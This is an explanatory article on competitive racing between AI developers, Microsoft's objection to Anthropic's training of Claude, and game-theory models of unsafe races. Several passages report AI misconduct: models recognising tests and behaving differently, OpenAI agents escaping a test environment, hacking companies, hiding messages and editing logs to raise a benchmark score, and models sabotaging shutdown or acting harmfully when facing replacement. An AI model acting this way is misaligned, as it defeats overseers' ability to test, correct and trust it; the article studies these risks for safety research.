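# Race-to-the-bottom dynamics between AI developers that dispute each other's safety methods

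## What a safety dispute between competing AI developers is

A safety dispute is a disagreement between AI developers about whether a training method yields a system that stays safe as it grows more capable. Suppose two companies are each building the most capable AI they can, using different training methods. People at each company sincerely believe that their own method will keep working as the models improve, and that the other company's will eventually produce a system nobody can control. There is no outside body whose ruling both companies would accept.

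A and B cannot both be right, but they can both be wrong, because their methods may both be safe or both be unsafe. If both are unsafe, each company has judged its rival's method correctly and its own incorrectly.

This would be an ordinary scientific disagreement if A and B were not also competing. Competition can turn into a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety effort because the others do or might, which leaves all of them worse off by their own standards. In the usual account, the competitors know what safety requires and skimp on it anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that even actors who try to behave responsibly are "likely to disagree about what is safe". In one public example of such a disagreement, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, objects to the way Anthropic trains its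 model Claude in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026).

A and B might disagree about how to treat the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Suppose A trains its model until that reasoning contains nothing objectionable, while B leaves the reasoning alone so that its staff can read it for signs of trouble. B has grounds for alarm, because training like A's may leave bad behaviour in place while teaching the model to hide its intent, as Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on the competing meanings of "AI alignment". A can reply that B is selling a model whose reasoning B itself finds objectionable.

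Developers can disagree even about a change that looks like pure improvement. A model that makes fewer false statements spreads less misinformation, but to someone who mainly fears that a future system will escape human control, it is also more competent and perhaps better at scheming. Jha and colleagues attribute such conflicts partly to different threat models, or ideas of where the harm would come from. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave it to later experiments to find out how often the conflict arises in practice.

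### Three kinds of unsafe competition

In the simplest case, a developer knowingly cuts corners. Developer A thinks a three-month test is worth doing but skips it because developer B will launch in two months. A would happily sign an agreement that required both companies to run the test.

Developers can also disagree about how large the danger is. If A puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent and B at 1 percent, they may agree about which precautions work, but B will still think most of them aren't worth the delay and won't see skipping them as cutting corners. Industry leaders differ in their public statements about the risk. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not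 zero".

In a safety dispute, two AI developers, A and B, may both take the danger seriously and spend heavily to reduce it, but they disagree about whose method is adequate. For example, A might put the chance of disaster at 2 percent if its own system comes first and 20 percent if B's does, while B has the figures reversed. A company that cuts corners sees delay as a sacrifice it would have to make for safety, and one that thinks the danger is small sees delay as a large sacrifice for little benefit. But A thinks delay adds to the danger by making it more likely that B's system arrives first, so it sees its own speed as a safety measure.

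Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this pattern "benevolent preemption" and finds it in the public reasoning of several developers, including Musk, who presented xAI as a corrective to competitors' misalignment. Such statements are suggestive at most, because a company with purely commercial motives would have every reason to make them too.

The three kinds overlap in practice. If B thinks the danger is tiny and trains carelessly as a result, A will judge B's system unsafe and will have the same reason to hurry. The same is true if A suspects B of skipping tests. But in each case A's reason to hurry comes from comparing its own system with B's, and neither a shared temptation to skimp nor a disagreement about the size of the danger involves that comparison by itself. The distinction also matters for remedies, because a binding rule that both must test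 would do much to reduce corner-cutting, but in a safety dispute A and B would have trouble agreeing on what the rule should require.

### Why testing does not settle it

Testing both systems can't easily settle the dispute, because tests examine today's models and the dispute is about their successors. Researchers who worry about AI takeover have no generally superhuman system to experiment on, as Jha and colleagues note, so they study stand-ins such as the apparent preferences of current models. Rendall and colleagues observe that training rewards a model for what it does, and that a wide variety of goals can produce the same conduct, so good behaviour in a stand-in doesn't show which goals produced it. A's model and B's could pass every test today and behave differently later, in situations that neither company thought to try.

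Models can also often detect tests, and sometimes behave differently when they do. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists this among the new obstacles to safety testing, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

A passed test is weaker evidence of safety when unsafe systems can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose, for illustration, that B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A's method produces an unsafe system. If a safe system always passes B's test and an unsafe one passes 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers B's estimate of that chance to about 9 percent. But if unsafe systems usually recognise the test, and so pass 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 47 percent. Repeating the test ten times adds little, since a system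 that recognised it once will probably recognise it again.

A failure is more informative than a pass. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (covered in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Altman said the episode had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and later said that development might have to slow. So a non-fatal accident can change minds about how large the danger is. It is much weaker evidence about whose method is worse, because rivals may have had similar accidents that nobody disclosed, and a developer can always answer that it has since fixed the fault.

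Secrecy makes the dispute harder to resolve. B can read what A publishes and pay to use A's finished models, but it can't see most of the training process they are arguing about. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy and to make cooperation on safety research harder. Competition already raises the stakes of the dispute, and if they are right, it also hides evidence that might resolve it.

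The decisive evidence may also come too late to use. A highly capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to deceive its makers and resist correction, so it might behave well until nobody could stop it. Experts disagree about whether people would notice in time. If bad goals show up gradually, in models still weak enough to correct, testing could settle more of the dispute between A and B than this account suggests. Otherwise, both companies would accept only the disaster itself as proof.

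### Equilibrium, prisoner's dilemma and hazard rate

Three terms from game theory help describe what A and B do while the question stays open. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own choice, though the result can be bad for everyone. A first-mover advantage is the extra gain from deploying before a rival, such as influence over technical standards or access to new markets. A shared catastrophe is a disaster that one developer's system causes and that harms every developer equally, including those that held back.

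*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, combines these ideas in a small model. Its players are two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to two companies. Each side chooses a careful pace or a fast one that gives less weight to reducing risk. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building AGI first, but a careful developer facing a fast one has a smaller chance, *x*. If either goes fast, both lose *c*, which stands for the shared catastrophe.

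Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, *x* is 25 percent, and *c* is 10. If both are careful, each expects 60. If only A goes fast, A expects 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 − 10 = 70, and B expects 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 − 10 = 30. If both go fast, each expects 50. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **A fast** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

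This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both go fast and get 50 when they could have had 60. Only the order of the payoffs matters for this result, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of AGI because they think racing is against the racer's own interest, given the added risks and the likelihood that it provokes the rival to race too.

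If *c* rises to 30, every payoff outside the careful–careful cell falls by 20. A now does better by staying careful when B is careful, getting 60 instead of the 50 it would get by going fast. If B goes fast, A still does better by going fast too, getting 30 instead of 10. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both companies are careful and one where both go fast, and both companies prefer the careful one. In general, the game becomes a coordination game when *c* passes a threshold equal to (0.5 − *x*) times the difference in value between coming first and coming second. The threshold in this example is 20.

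The LessWrong post derives a similar switch using probabilities. Suppose a new system has probability *q* of causing disaster, winning is worth *W*, a disaster would cause a loss of *D*, and the outcome is worth zero if nobody builds. Building while the rival holds off is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 percent. If they think it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

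Remarks by two chief executives in Davos in January 2026 fit a coordination game better than the classic prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes. Asked if he would support pausing on the condition that all his competitors did the same, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed. In a true prisoner's dilemma the honest answer would be no, because each developer would prefer to keep racing even if its rivals paused. In a coordination game, good assurance that the rival has stopped should be enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a case that fits these remarks fairly well, in which both sides prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race but each fears pausing while the other races on to a risky victory. However, the answers committed neither of them to anything. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, and a 2026 petition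 signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies accepts that no laboratory can slow down alone.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which opens with the Davos exchange, replaces the single choice of pace with a race that unfolds over time. Its model uses a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A steady hazard rate of 2 percent a year leaves about an 82 percent chance of getting through a decade. In the model, the rate depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and the danger ends when development stops. When the hazard is low relative to the profit from continuing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the hazard is high relative to that profit, the firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

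Both models leave out the safety dispute. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two sides perceive the risks identically, and they list differing perceptions among the things that would change the game. Fudenberg and Koh treat the hazard as a known quantity that is the same whichever firm leads. But A and B each think the hazard jumps when the other takes the lead, so they would fill in the table with different numbers and may not even agree on which game they are playing.

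### What a neutral arbiter would need

A neutral arbiter is a body that has the access, skill and independence to judge a safety dispute, and whose verdict both sides would accept. These conditions apply equally to an outside auditor, a government tester or a rival running its own tests.

An arbiter would need access to more than the finished product. A and B disagree about how a method will behave as models grow, so the arbiter would want the training records, the failed runs and the unreleased models, as well as a way to observe a model without the model recognising that it is being tested. It would need this from both companies, because judging A's method alone would not show whether B's is any better.

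Part of an auditor's skill is knowing which question to ask. Jha and colleagues warn that an auditor can check a model for demographic bias when the real worry is whether it could copy itself and escape control, or the other way round. They criticize the European Union's AI Act for discussing audits without distinguishing between such aims. An arbiter between developers A and B would also have to make forecasts, because the systems in dispute don't exist yet.

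An independent arbiter cannot be one that either company pays in a way that could sway the result, and probably cannot be one that answers to a government that favours one of them. It must also be intellectually independent. Jha and colleagues cite research showing that people who work on AI ethics and people who work on AI safety mostly cite others in their own group. An arbiter whose whole staff learned the subject at A, or in the tradition A comes from, might take no money from A and still share the assumptions that B disputes.

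Meeting the other conditions does not guarantee that both sides will accept the result. A and B would have to agree beforehand on what evidence counts and on what each will do if it loses, such as stop using its method or delay a release. Otherwise the loser can attack the test, and the dispute shifts from training methods to the arbiter. They would also need a plan in case the arbiter finds both methods unsafe or reports that there is not yet enough evidence to decide between them.

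## Microsoft's objection to how Anthropic trains Claude

Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman opened an unusually detailed safety dispute with an essay published on 16 September 2026. He thinks that training Claude on its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values and conduct it wants from Claude, could make later systems impossible to control. Anthropic also writes in the constitution that it doesn't know whether Claude has moral status, meaning that Claude's interests would matter for Claude's own sake. Both companies want an AI that people can correct and switch off, but they disagree about what a developer should teach a model about itself to achieve that.

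### What Anthropic wrote, and why

Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026 and uses it in training. In passages that Suleyman quotes, the company writes that it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient" (a being with moral status) but thinks the issue "live enough to warrant caution". Anthropic also encourages Claude to think of its values as its own, although the company gave it those values. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this as a sign that Anthropic wants Claude to be a free agent, or at least to see itself as one.

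Much of the constitution is about control. Anthropic's highest priority is that Claude not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, including a decision to retrain it or shut it down. Anthropic ranks this above Claude's other ethical values because training is imperfect, and a version of Claude could have bad values without anyone, including Claude, noticing. Claude may object openly and refuse to help with something it finds wrong, even if Anthropic asks, but it may not lie, sabotage work or escape to get its way.

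Anthropic also gives reasons for not training for obedience alone. If a purely obedient model stopped deferring to people in some unforeseen situation, it would have no other values to restrain it. The company also worries that training a model to be indifferent and compliant could have side effects on its other behaviour. People have long experience of human-like minds and almost none of alien ones, so Anthropic prefers not to move further from human-like minds than necessary. It concedes that this middle course is messy and carries some of the risks of both extremes.

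On moral status, Anthropic writes that it could train Claude to deny being conscious. It chooses not to because it doesn't think the evidence supports a confident denial, and it doesn't want to train a model to hold unsupported beliefs.

Some of Anthropic's welfare measures also have a safety purpose. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models and to interview each model before retiring it. One reason it gave was that, in tests, some Claude models had taken harmful steps when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. So Anthropic expects that at least some attention to a model's apparent interests will make shutdown easier, while Suleyman expects such attention to make it harder.

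### Circular reasoning, human-like traits and biology

Suleyman accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning. Neither side disputes that Anthropic trains Claude on text about its uncertain moral status, or that Claude then talks fluently about that uncertainty in the first person. Those remarks are poor evidence of an inner life, because the training would produce them whether or not Claude had one. Suleyman calls the result "an epistemic hall of mirrors", a phrase that Constantin (2026) highlights in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*.

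But Suleyman adds that Anthropic treats the remarks as a sign that Claude may be a moral patient, and the constitution contradicts him. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that its own documents shape what Claude says about consciousness, so it doesn't count Claude's reports as evidence of whether Claude is conscious. Suleyman's criticism of the company's conduct is stronger. After retiring Claude Opus 3, Anthropic interviewed the model about its preferences and then set up a blog for it, because the model had produced a request to keep sharing its "musings and reflections". Anthropic could do that as an easy precaution without taking the request at face value, though I suspect many of the blog's readers would miss the distinction.

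Suleyman objects to passages in which Anthropic encourages Claude to "embrace certain human-like qualities", use its judgement and keep a clear sense of what it values. He expects a model trained this way to imitate people more generally, and so to present itself as having desires and a well-being that deserves protection. Whether that happens depends on how much the constitution adds to what the model has already learned. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before a developer starts shaping their character, including a lot about feelings, captivity and the fear of death. Anthropic tries to steer what Claude takes from that writing by asking it to work out what memory or continuity means for an entity of its kind, without assuming that the human case applies.

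*Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness* (Dastin, 2026) reports that Suleyman wants developers to remove all speculation about consciousness from training documents. But deleting those passages would also remove the guidance they give the model, and the model could still draw on the human writing it was trained on. Training a model to deny consciousness would be a different intervention, with different risks.

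Suleyman's remaining objection is that consciousness is very likely biological. Citing the neuroscientist Anil Seth, he argues that experience probably evolved to help organisms stay alive, and that a language model has no body to regulate. This is partly a philosophical position, and no test of Claude could settle it today. Suleyman opens by stating flatly that AIs are not conscious, but later grants that the science isn't settled and that consciousness "may" arise only in living systems. An AI welfare researcher at Anthropic has put the chance that Claude is conscious at about 15 percent, according to *禁止虐待Claude* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

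The size of that chance affects what each side should be willing to risk. If it is zero, Claude has no welfare that matters for its own sake, and even a slight loss of control is hard to justify by concern for it. At 15 percent, that concern might justify a small loss of control, but not a large one.

### The step to loss of control

Someone could accept all three concerns and still doubt that Claude's successors will be uncontrollable. Suleyman's conclusion also depends on a forecast that a model which has learned it may deserve protection will act as though it is entitled to freedoms and rights, and that people will then struggle to control it once it is more capable than they are. This forecast doesn't depend on his view of biology, because an unconscious system could act on a learned claim to rights just as a conscious one could.

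For the forecast to come true, the model has to act on what it has learned to say about itself, not merely repeat it. Its apparent sense of entitlement has to extend to shutdown and retraining, and outweigh its training, under the same constitution, to accept both. The effect also has to persist or grow as models become more capable. Suleyman argues at length that the constitution shapes how Claude presents itself, but he has much less evidence for the later steps, which are where he and Anthropic disagree.

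He has also made stronger and weaker versions of the forecast. In the essay, he wrote that controlling such a system "may well be impossible". In the interview with Dastin, he said only that such training would make it "a lot harder" to switch Claude off or control it. The weaker version is much easier to test and considerably more likely to be true.

Suleyman's most vivid example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, roughly 1,200 agents built a hidden message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it and edited their logs to cover their tracks, all to get a higher benchmark score. He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that their creators had unfairly imprisoned them. A grievance could indeed give such agents another motive, but OpenAI hadn't trained them on Claude's constitution, and pursuing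 a score was enough to make them behave this way. The incident is therefore better evidence that capable agents are dangerous than that Anthropic's constitution makes them more dangerous.

### An experiment that would bear on the forecast

Researchers could test the weaker version of the forecast by training matched models. They would start from one base model and train several versions of it, identical except for what the training text contains about moral status:

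- the full constitution
- the constitution without its passages on consciousness and welfare, which is roughly what Suleyman asks for
- the constitution with a flat denial of consciousness in place of those passages
- the constitution with neutral text of the same length in their place, to check that the sheer amount of text makes no difference

Each version would need several training runs, because two runs on the same text can differ by chance. A fuller design would also vary the human-like character separately, since Suleyman objects to both and either alone might cause the harm.

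The researchers would then give every version long tasks and interrupt them with a shutdown, a correction or news that the model will be replaced. They would count actions such as disabling the shutdown script, copying files elsewhere or lying about what the model had done. They would record sad remarks about shutdown separately, because a model can make them and still comply. In some trials, a user would spend an hour trying to persuade the model that its makers were mistreating it. If the disputed passages make a model easier to turn against its developer, I expect the difference to appear first in those trials.

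Rare behaviour takes many trials to measure. If one version interfered with shutdown in 1 percent of trials and another in 2 percent, researchers would need about 2,300 trials of each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would also have to repeat the comparison across models of different sizes, because the dispute is about more capable successors. A gap that widened with size would be strong evidence for Suleyman. If the version trained to deny consciousness resisted more, that would support Anthropic. Finding no gap in today's models would count somewhat against Suleyman, though he could reasonably answer that he was warning about superintelligence.

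Chua, Betley and colleagues came fairly close to this in *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026). They took GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that normally denies being conscious, and trained it to claim to be conscious and have feelings. The retrained model then expressed opinions that were not in its new training examples. It objected to monitoring of its reasoning, described shutdown as sad and expressed a wish for more autonomy from its developer. It also acted on some of these opinions in practical tasks but remained cooperative.

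This is the best evidence I know of for Suleyman's forecast, because changing how the model described itself also changed its attitudes about oversight. The result still falls well short of a system that nobody can control. The researchers trained the model to assert consciousness, whereas Anthropic teaches uncertainty, and they didn't include anything like the constitution's lengthy case for accepting correction. Future tests should combine uncertainty with that case, as Anthropic does.

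Resistance to shutdown can also appear without any such training text. In *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple tasks and told them that a shutdown might interrupt the work. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, in some conditions up to 97 percent of the time. The rate varied with the prompt's wording, including how strongly it evoked self-preservation. Removing welfare language may therefore remove one cause of resistance but leave others.

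### Microsoft's alternative code

Two days before the essay, Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation on Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Its opening premise is that "people matter more than AI" (quoted in Reece, 2026, a personal blog).

*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes a chain of command in Microsoft's draft code that puts the code first, the policies of the business deploying the model second and the user's preferences third. Under the draft, models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must not hide information from human auditors. Autonomous work needs an agreed stopping point, after which a model may not continue without new authorisation. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson,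 2026) notes that when a model hands work to other AI systems, those systems must also obey shutdown instructions.

The two companies ask for nearly the same conduct on shutdown. Both also want their models to refuse in some cases. A Microsoft model is supposed to fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. But Microsoft points its models to a written rule as the basis for refusing, while Anthropic wants Claude to feel free to refuse as a "conscientious objector". Constantin reports that Suleyman called this term "a deeply loaded historical and legal description".

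Anthropic's worry about purely obedient models applies to Microsoft's approach, because no set of rules covers every situation. Microsoft could answer that it plans to build systems that will face fewer unexpected situations. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the company's goal as AI that is "problem-oriented" and tends towards particular domains, rather than an unlimited entity with a high degree of autonomy. How well that answer works depends on whether customers will accept narrower systems when rivals sell general ones.

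Microsoft had not yet used the code in training when it published the draft. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the company planned a revised version towards the end of 2026, to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. Hennis notes that Microsoft describes the draft as a north star, not as a guarantee of present performance. Suleyman was therefore comparing a method that already shapes Claude, a widely used model whose record can count against Anthropic, with one that had no record yet.

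### The dispute up to December 2026

Suleyman's case against model welfare is older than the constitution, and its emphasis has changed. In August 2025 he warned mainly about harm to people, saying that treating AI as though it could be conscious would feed delusions and dependence and "prey on our psychological vulnerabilities" (Jackson, 2025, *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious is 'Dangerous'*). By June 2026 he was criticising the constitution, calling its speculation about consciousness "really, really dangerous" (eWeek, 2026, *Microsoft AI Chief Calls Claude Consciousness Speculation 'Dangerous'*). The September essay focused mainly on loss of control.

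Anthropic did not change its approach. In October it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, to take effect on 12 November. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* describes the ban as covering only extreme cases, not users who swear at Claude in frustration. Neither Dastin nor TechSpot quotes a reply from Anthropic to Suleyman. The explanations in the constitution remain the fullest answer to him, although Anthropic wrote them months before his essay.

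On a podcast that TechSpot covered on 1 December, the host asked Suleyman whether Microsoft would ever adopt a similar approach. "No. Not while I'm around," he said. He argued that telling a model in training that its developer will protect its welfare makes things "extremely difficult to control". He also called the instruction to act as a conscientious objector a self-fulfilling prophecy. He offered no new evidence for the forecast, and the two companies were no closer to a test that both would accept.

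### What each company stands to gain

Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic, a customer and a competitor. The companies announced in November 2025 that Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. As a shareholder and supplier, Microsoft loses if Suleyman's warning drives customers away from Claude. But Constantin also reports that in June 2026 Suleyman said Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" what it pays Anthropic for models. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Is Exploiting Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model* describes how Microsoft sells its own models under the slogan "humanist superintelligence". Publicly arguing that a rival's model isn't humanist enough is good advertising for them.

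Anthropic also has commercial reasons to defend its method. Claude's character is part of the product, and retraining it to satisfy a competitor would be expensive and embarrassing. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Huxiu reports that about 80 of the 261 pages in Anthropic's draft prospectus were warnings, including that its models might resist shutdown or attempt some form of blackmail. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence that the risks are large, but it does show that Anthropic doesn't tell investors it has solved the problem.

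These interests are a reason to check each company's claims carefully, but a critic with a stake in the dispute may still be right, and commercial pressure can shape sincere beliefs. Suleyman credits Anthropic with "seriousness and good faith". He also asks for shared norms on how developers write training documents, which is very different from arguing that Microsoft must reach superintelligence first.

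### OpenAI's and Musk's answers

OpenAI's current position has something in common with both Microsoft's and Anthropic's. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company reorganised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. Suleyman would presumably welcome the priority on human intent. But OpenAI also thinks more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them why its principles matter. That is close to Anthropic's reasoning about rules, and it exposes OpenAI to some of the same objections about training a model to rely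 on its own judgement.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has proposed a different foundation. In a 2023 television interview, he argued that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. But an AI that found people interesting might keep them around to study without leaving them in charge. It could also resist shutdown so that it could keep learning. An AI with Musk's aim would therefore need a separate commitment to accept correction, which Anthropic and Microsoft already agree on.

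## How a race lowers safety when developers agree about the risk

Two developers can agree about which precautions work, how long they take and how likely a disaster is without them, and still skimp on safety because each wants to finish first. Models of this simpler race give a baseline for judging how much danger a dispute like the one between Microsoft and Anthropic adds.

### Capability, safety and enmity

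Several later models build on the one in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first, so an increase in safety lowers a team's score as much as an equal decrease in capability would.

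Only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, notes that this makes the disaster a shared catastrophe. The term *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Between companies, enmity could consist mostly of lost profit.

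Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can stay behind and let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Or it can cut its own precautions far enough to overtake. To make up the gap it needs a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ. The follower gains by overtaking when

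*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The follower will therefore overtake the leader if the leader's safety exceeds Δ/*e*. The leader has no reason to choose less safety than that, because it already wins at that level. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader's safety is Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller.

Armstrong and colleagues state the same formula with a brief justification. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as a limiting case of a more general model and add the follower's safety level, which is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. At those levels the two scores tie, and in the model the leader wins ties. The leader would lose if it took any more precautions.

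With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The follower chooses 0.2. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, almost exactly what the follower would get by overtaking. If enmity rises to 1, the follower is willing to run a bigger risk to avoid losing, so the leader lowers its safety level to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The size of the lead and the leader's knowledge of the danger haven't changed.

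With enmity at 0.5, both teams would be better off if the leader took complete precautions and the follower let it win. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the follower could then overtake the leader with a safety level just under 0.8, which is worth more to it than 0.5. The leader would respond by cutting its own precautions slightly, the follower would cut again, and so on until their payoffs fell to 0.4 and 0.2. With enmity at 1, the follower gets nothing if the leader wins, however careful the leader is, so it has no stake in the leader's safety.

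### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also ask how dangerous such a race is on average, before anyone knows who will lead. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, and compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas with the maximum set to 2. At that setting, the strongest possible team could take complete precautions and still beat the weakest.

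| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no capability is known | If each team knows its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, because the leader is more likely to have someone close behind. They can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With a maximum capability of 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

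Ignorance is safest because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind doesn't know whether taking more risk would help it. Public knowledge is often the most dangerous, because two teams that know they are nearly level will both cut their precautions sharply. But when capability matters little and enmity is modest, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. With a maximum capability of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk for two teams is 67 percent if capabilities are public and 78 percent if each team knows only its own.

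In this model, the developer with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a parameter *m*, called decisiveness. A developer with a net lead of 0.2 (after subtracting what each side spends on safety) wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and 88 percent when *m* is 10, and its chance of winning approaches 100 percent as *m* grows without limit. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because developers are more tempted to cut corners when doing so reliably wins the race.

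Luck also changes the finding about information. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete much harder. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, the first effect is stronger and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6, where a developer with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time. Above that point, private knowledge is safer. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge in their model, but AI developers can hardly return to it. They release models that their competitors can test, which puts them somewhere between the private and public cases.

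The gap between the leader and the laggard can also either raise or lower the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of technology races between states, predicts that a moderately hostile laggard won't use a risky technology until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related model in which a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high.

The paper illustrates its own results with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind in long-range missiles and rushed to build them. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite about four months later. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and they show haste more clearly than neglect of safety.

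Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's experiments are dangerous too, both sides invest less in safety, because each side's own precautions protect it less when its rival may cause a disaster anyway. This version is closer to AI development, in which several companies test powerful systems at the same time.

### Market structure and the critical market size

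In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give firms budgets instead of fixed capabilities. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

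Their model also has a critical market size, below which a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain on balance. In larger markets, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms still race.

As a rough example, suppose a safe success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, while every firm loses 400 in a catastrophe. If competition is mild enough to keep the risk at 15 percent, achieving AGI is worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25 to the winner. If more firms join and the risk rises to 25 percent, it is worth −25. But a firm that drops out while the others carry on at the same risk still has a 25 percent chance of losing 400, an expected payoff of −100, so it is better off staying in and hoping to win. Dziuda gives the same reason in a University of Chicago Harris School article (2026), which says that firms race "because other firms are racing" and that a catastrophe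 would hit them whether or not they took part.

This could help explain why some company leaders warn about AI and build it anyway. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support common rules because such rules would relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals. A leader whose company is speeding up may therefore be sincere when he says the whole industry should slow down, though the model can't show that any particular leader is.

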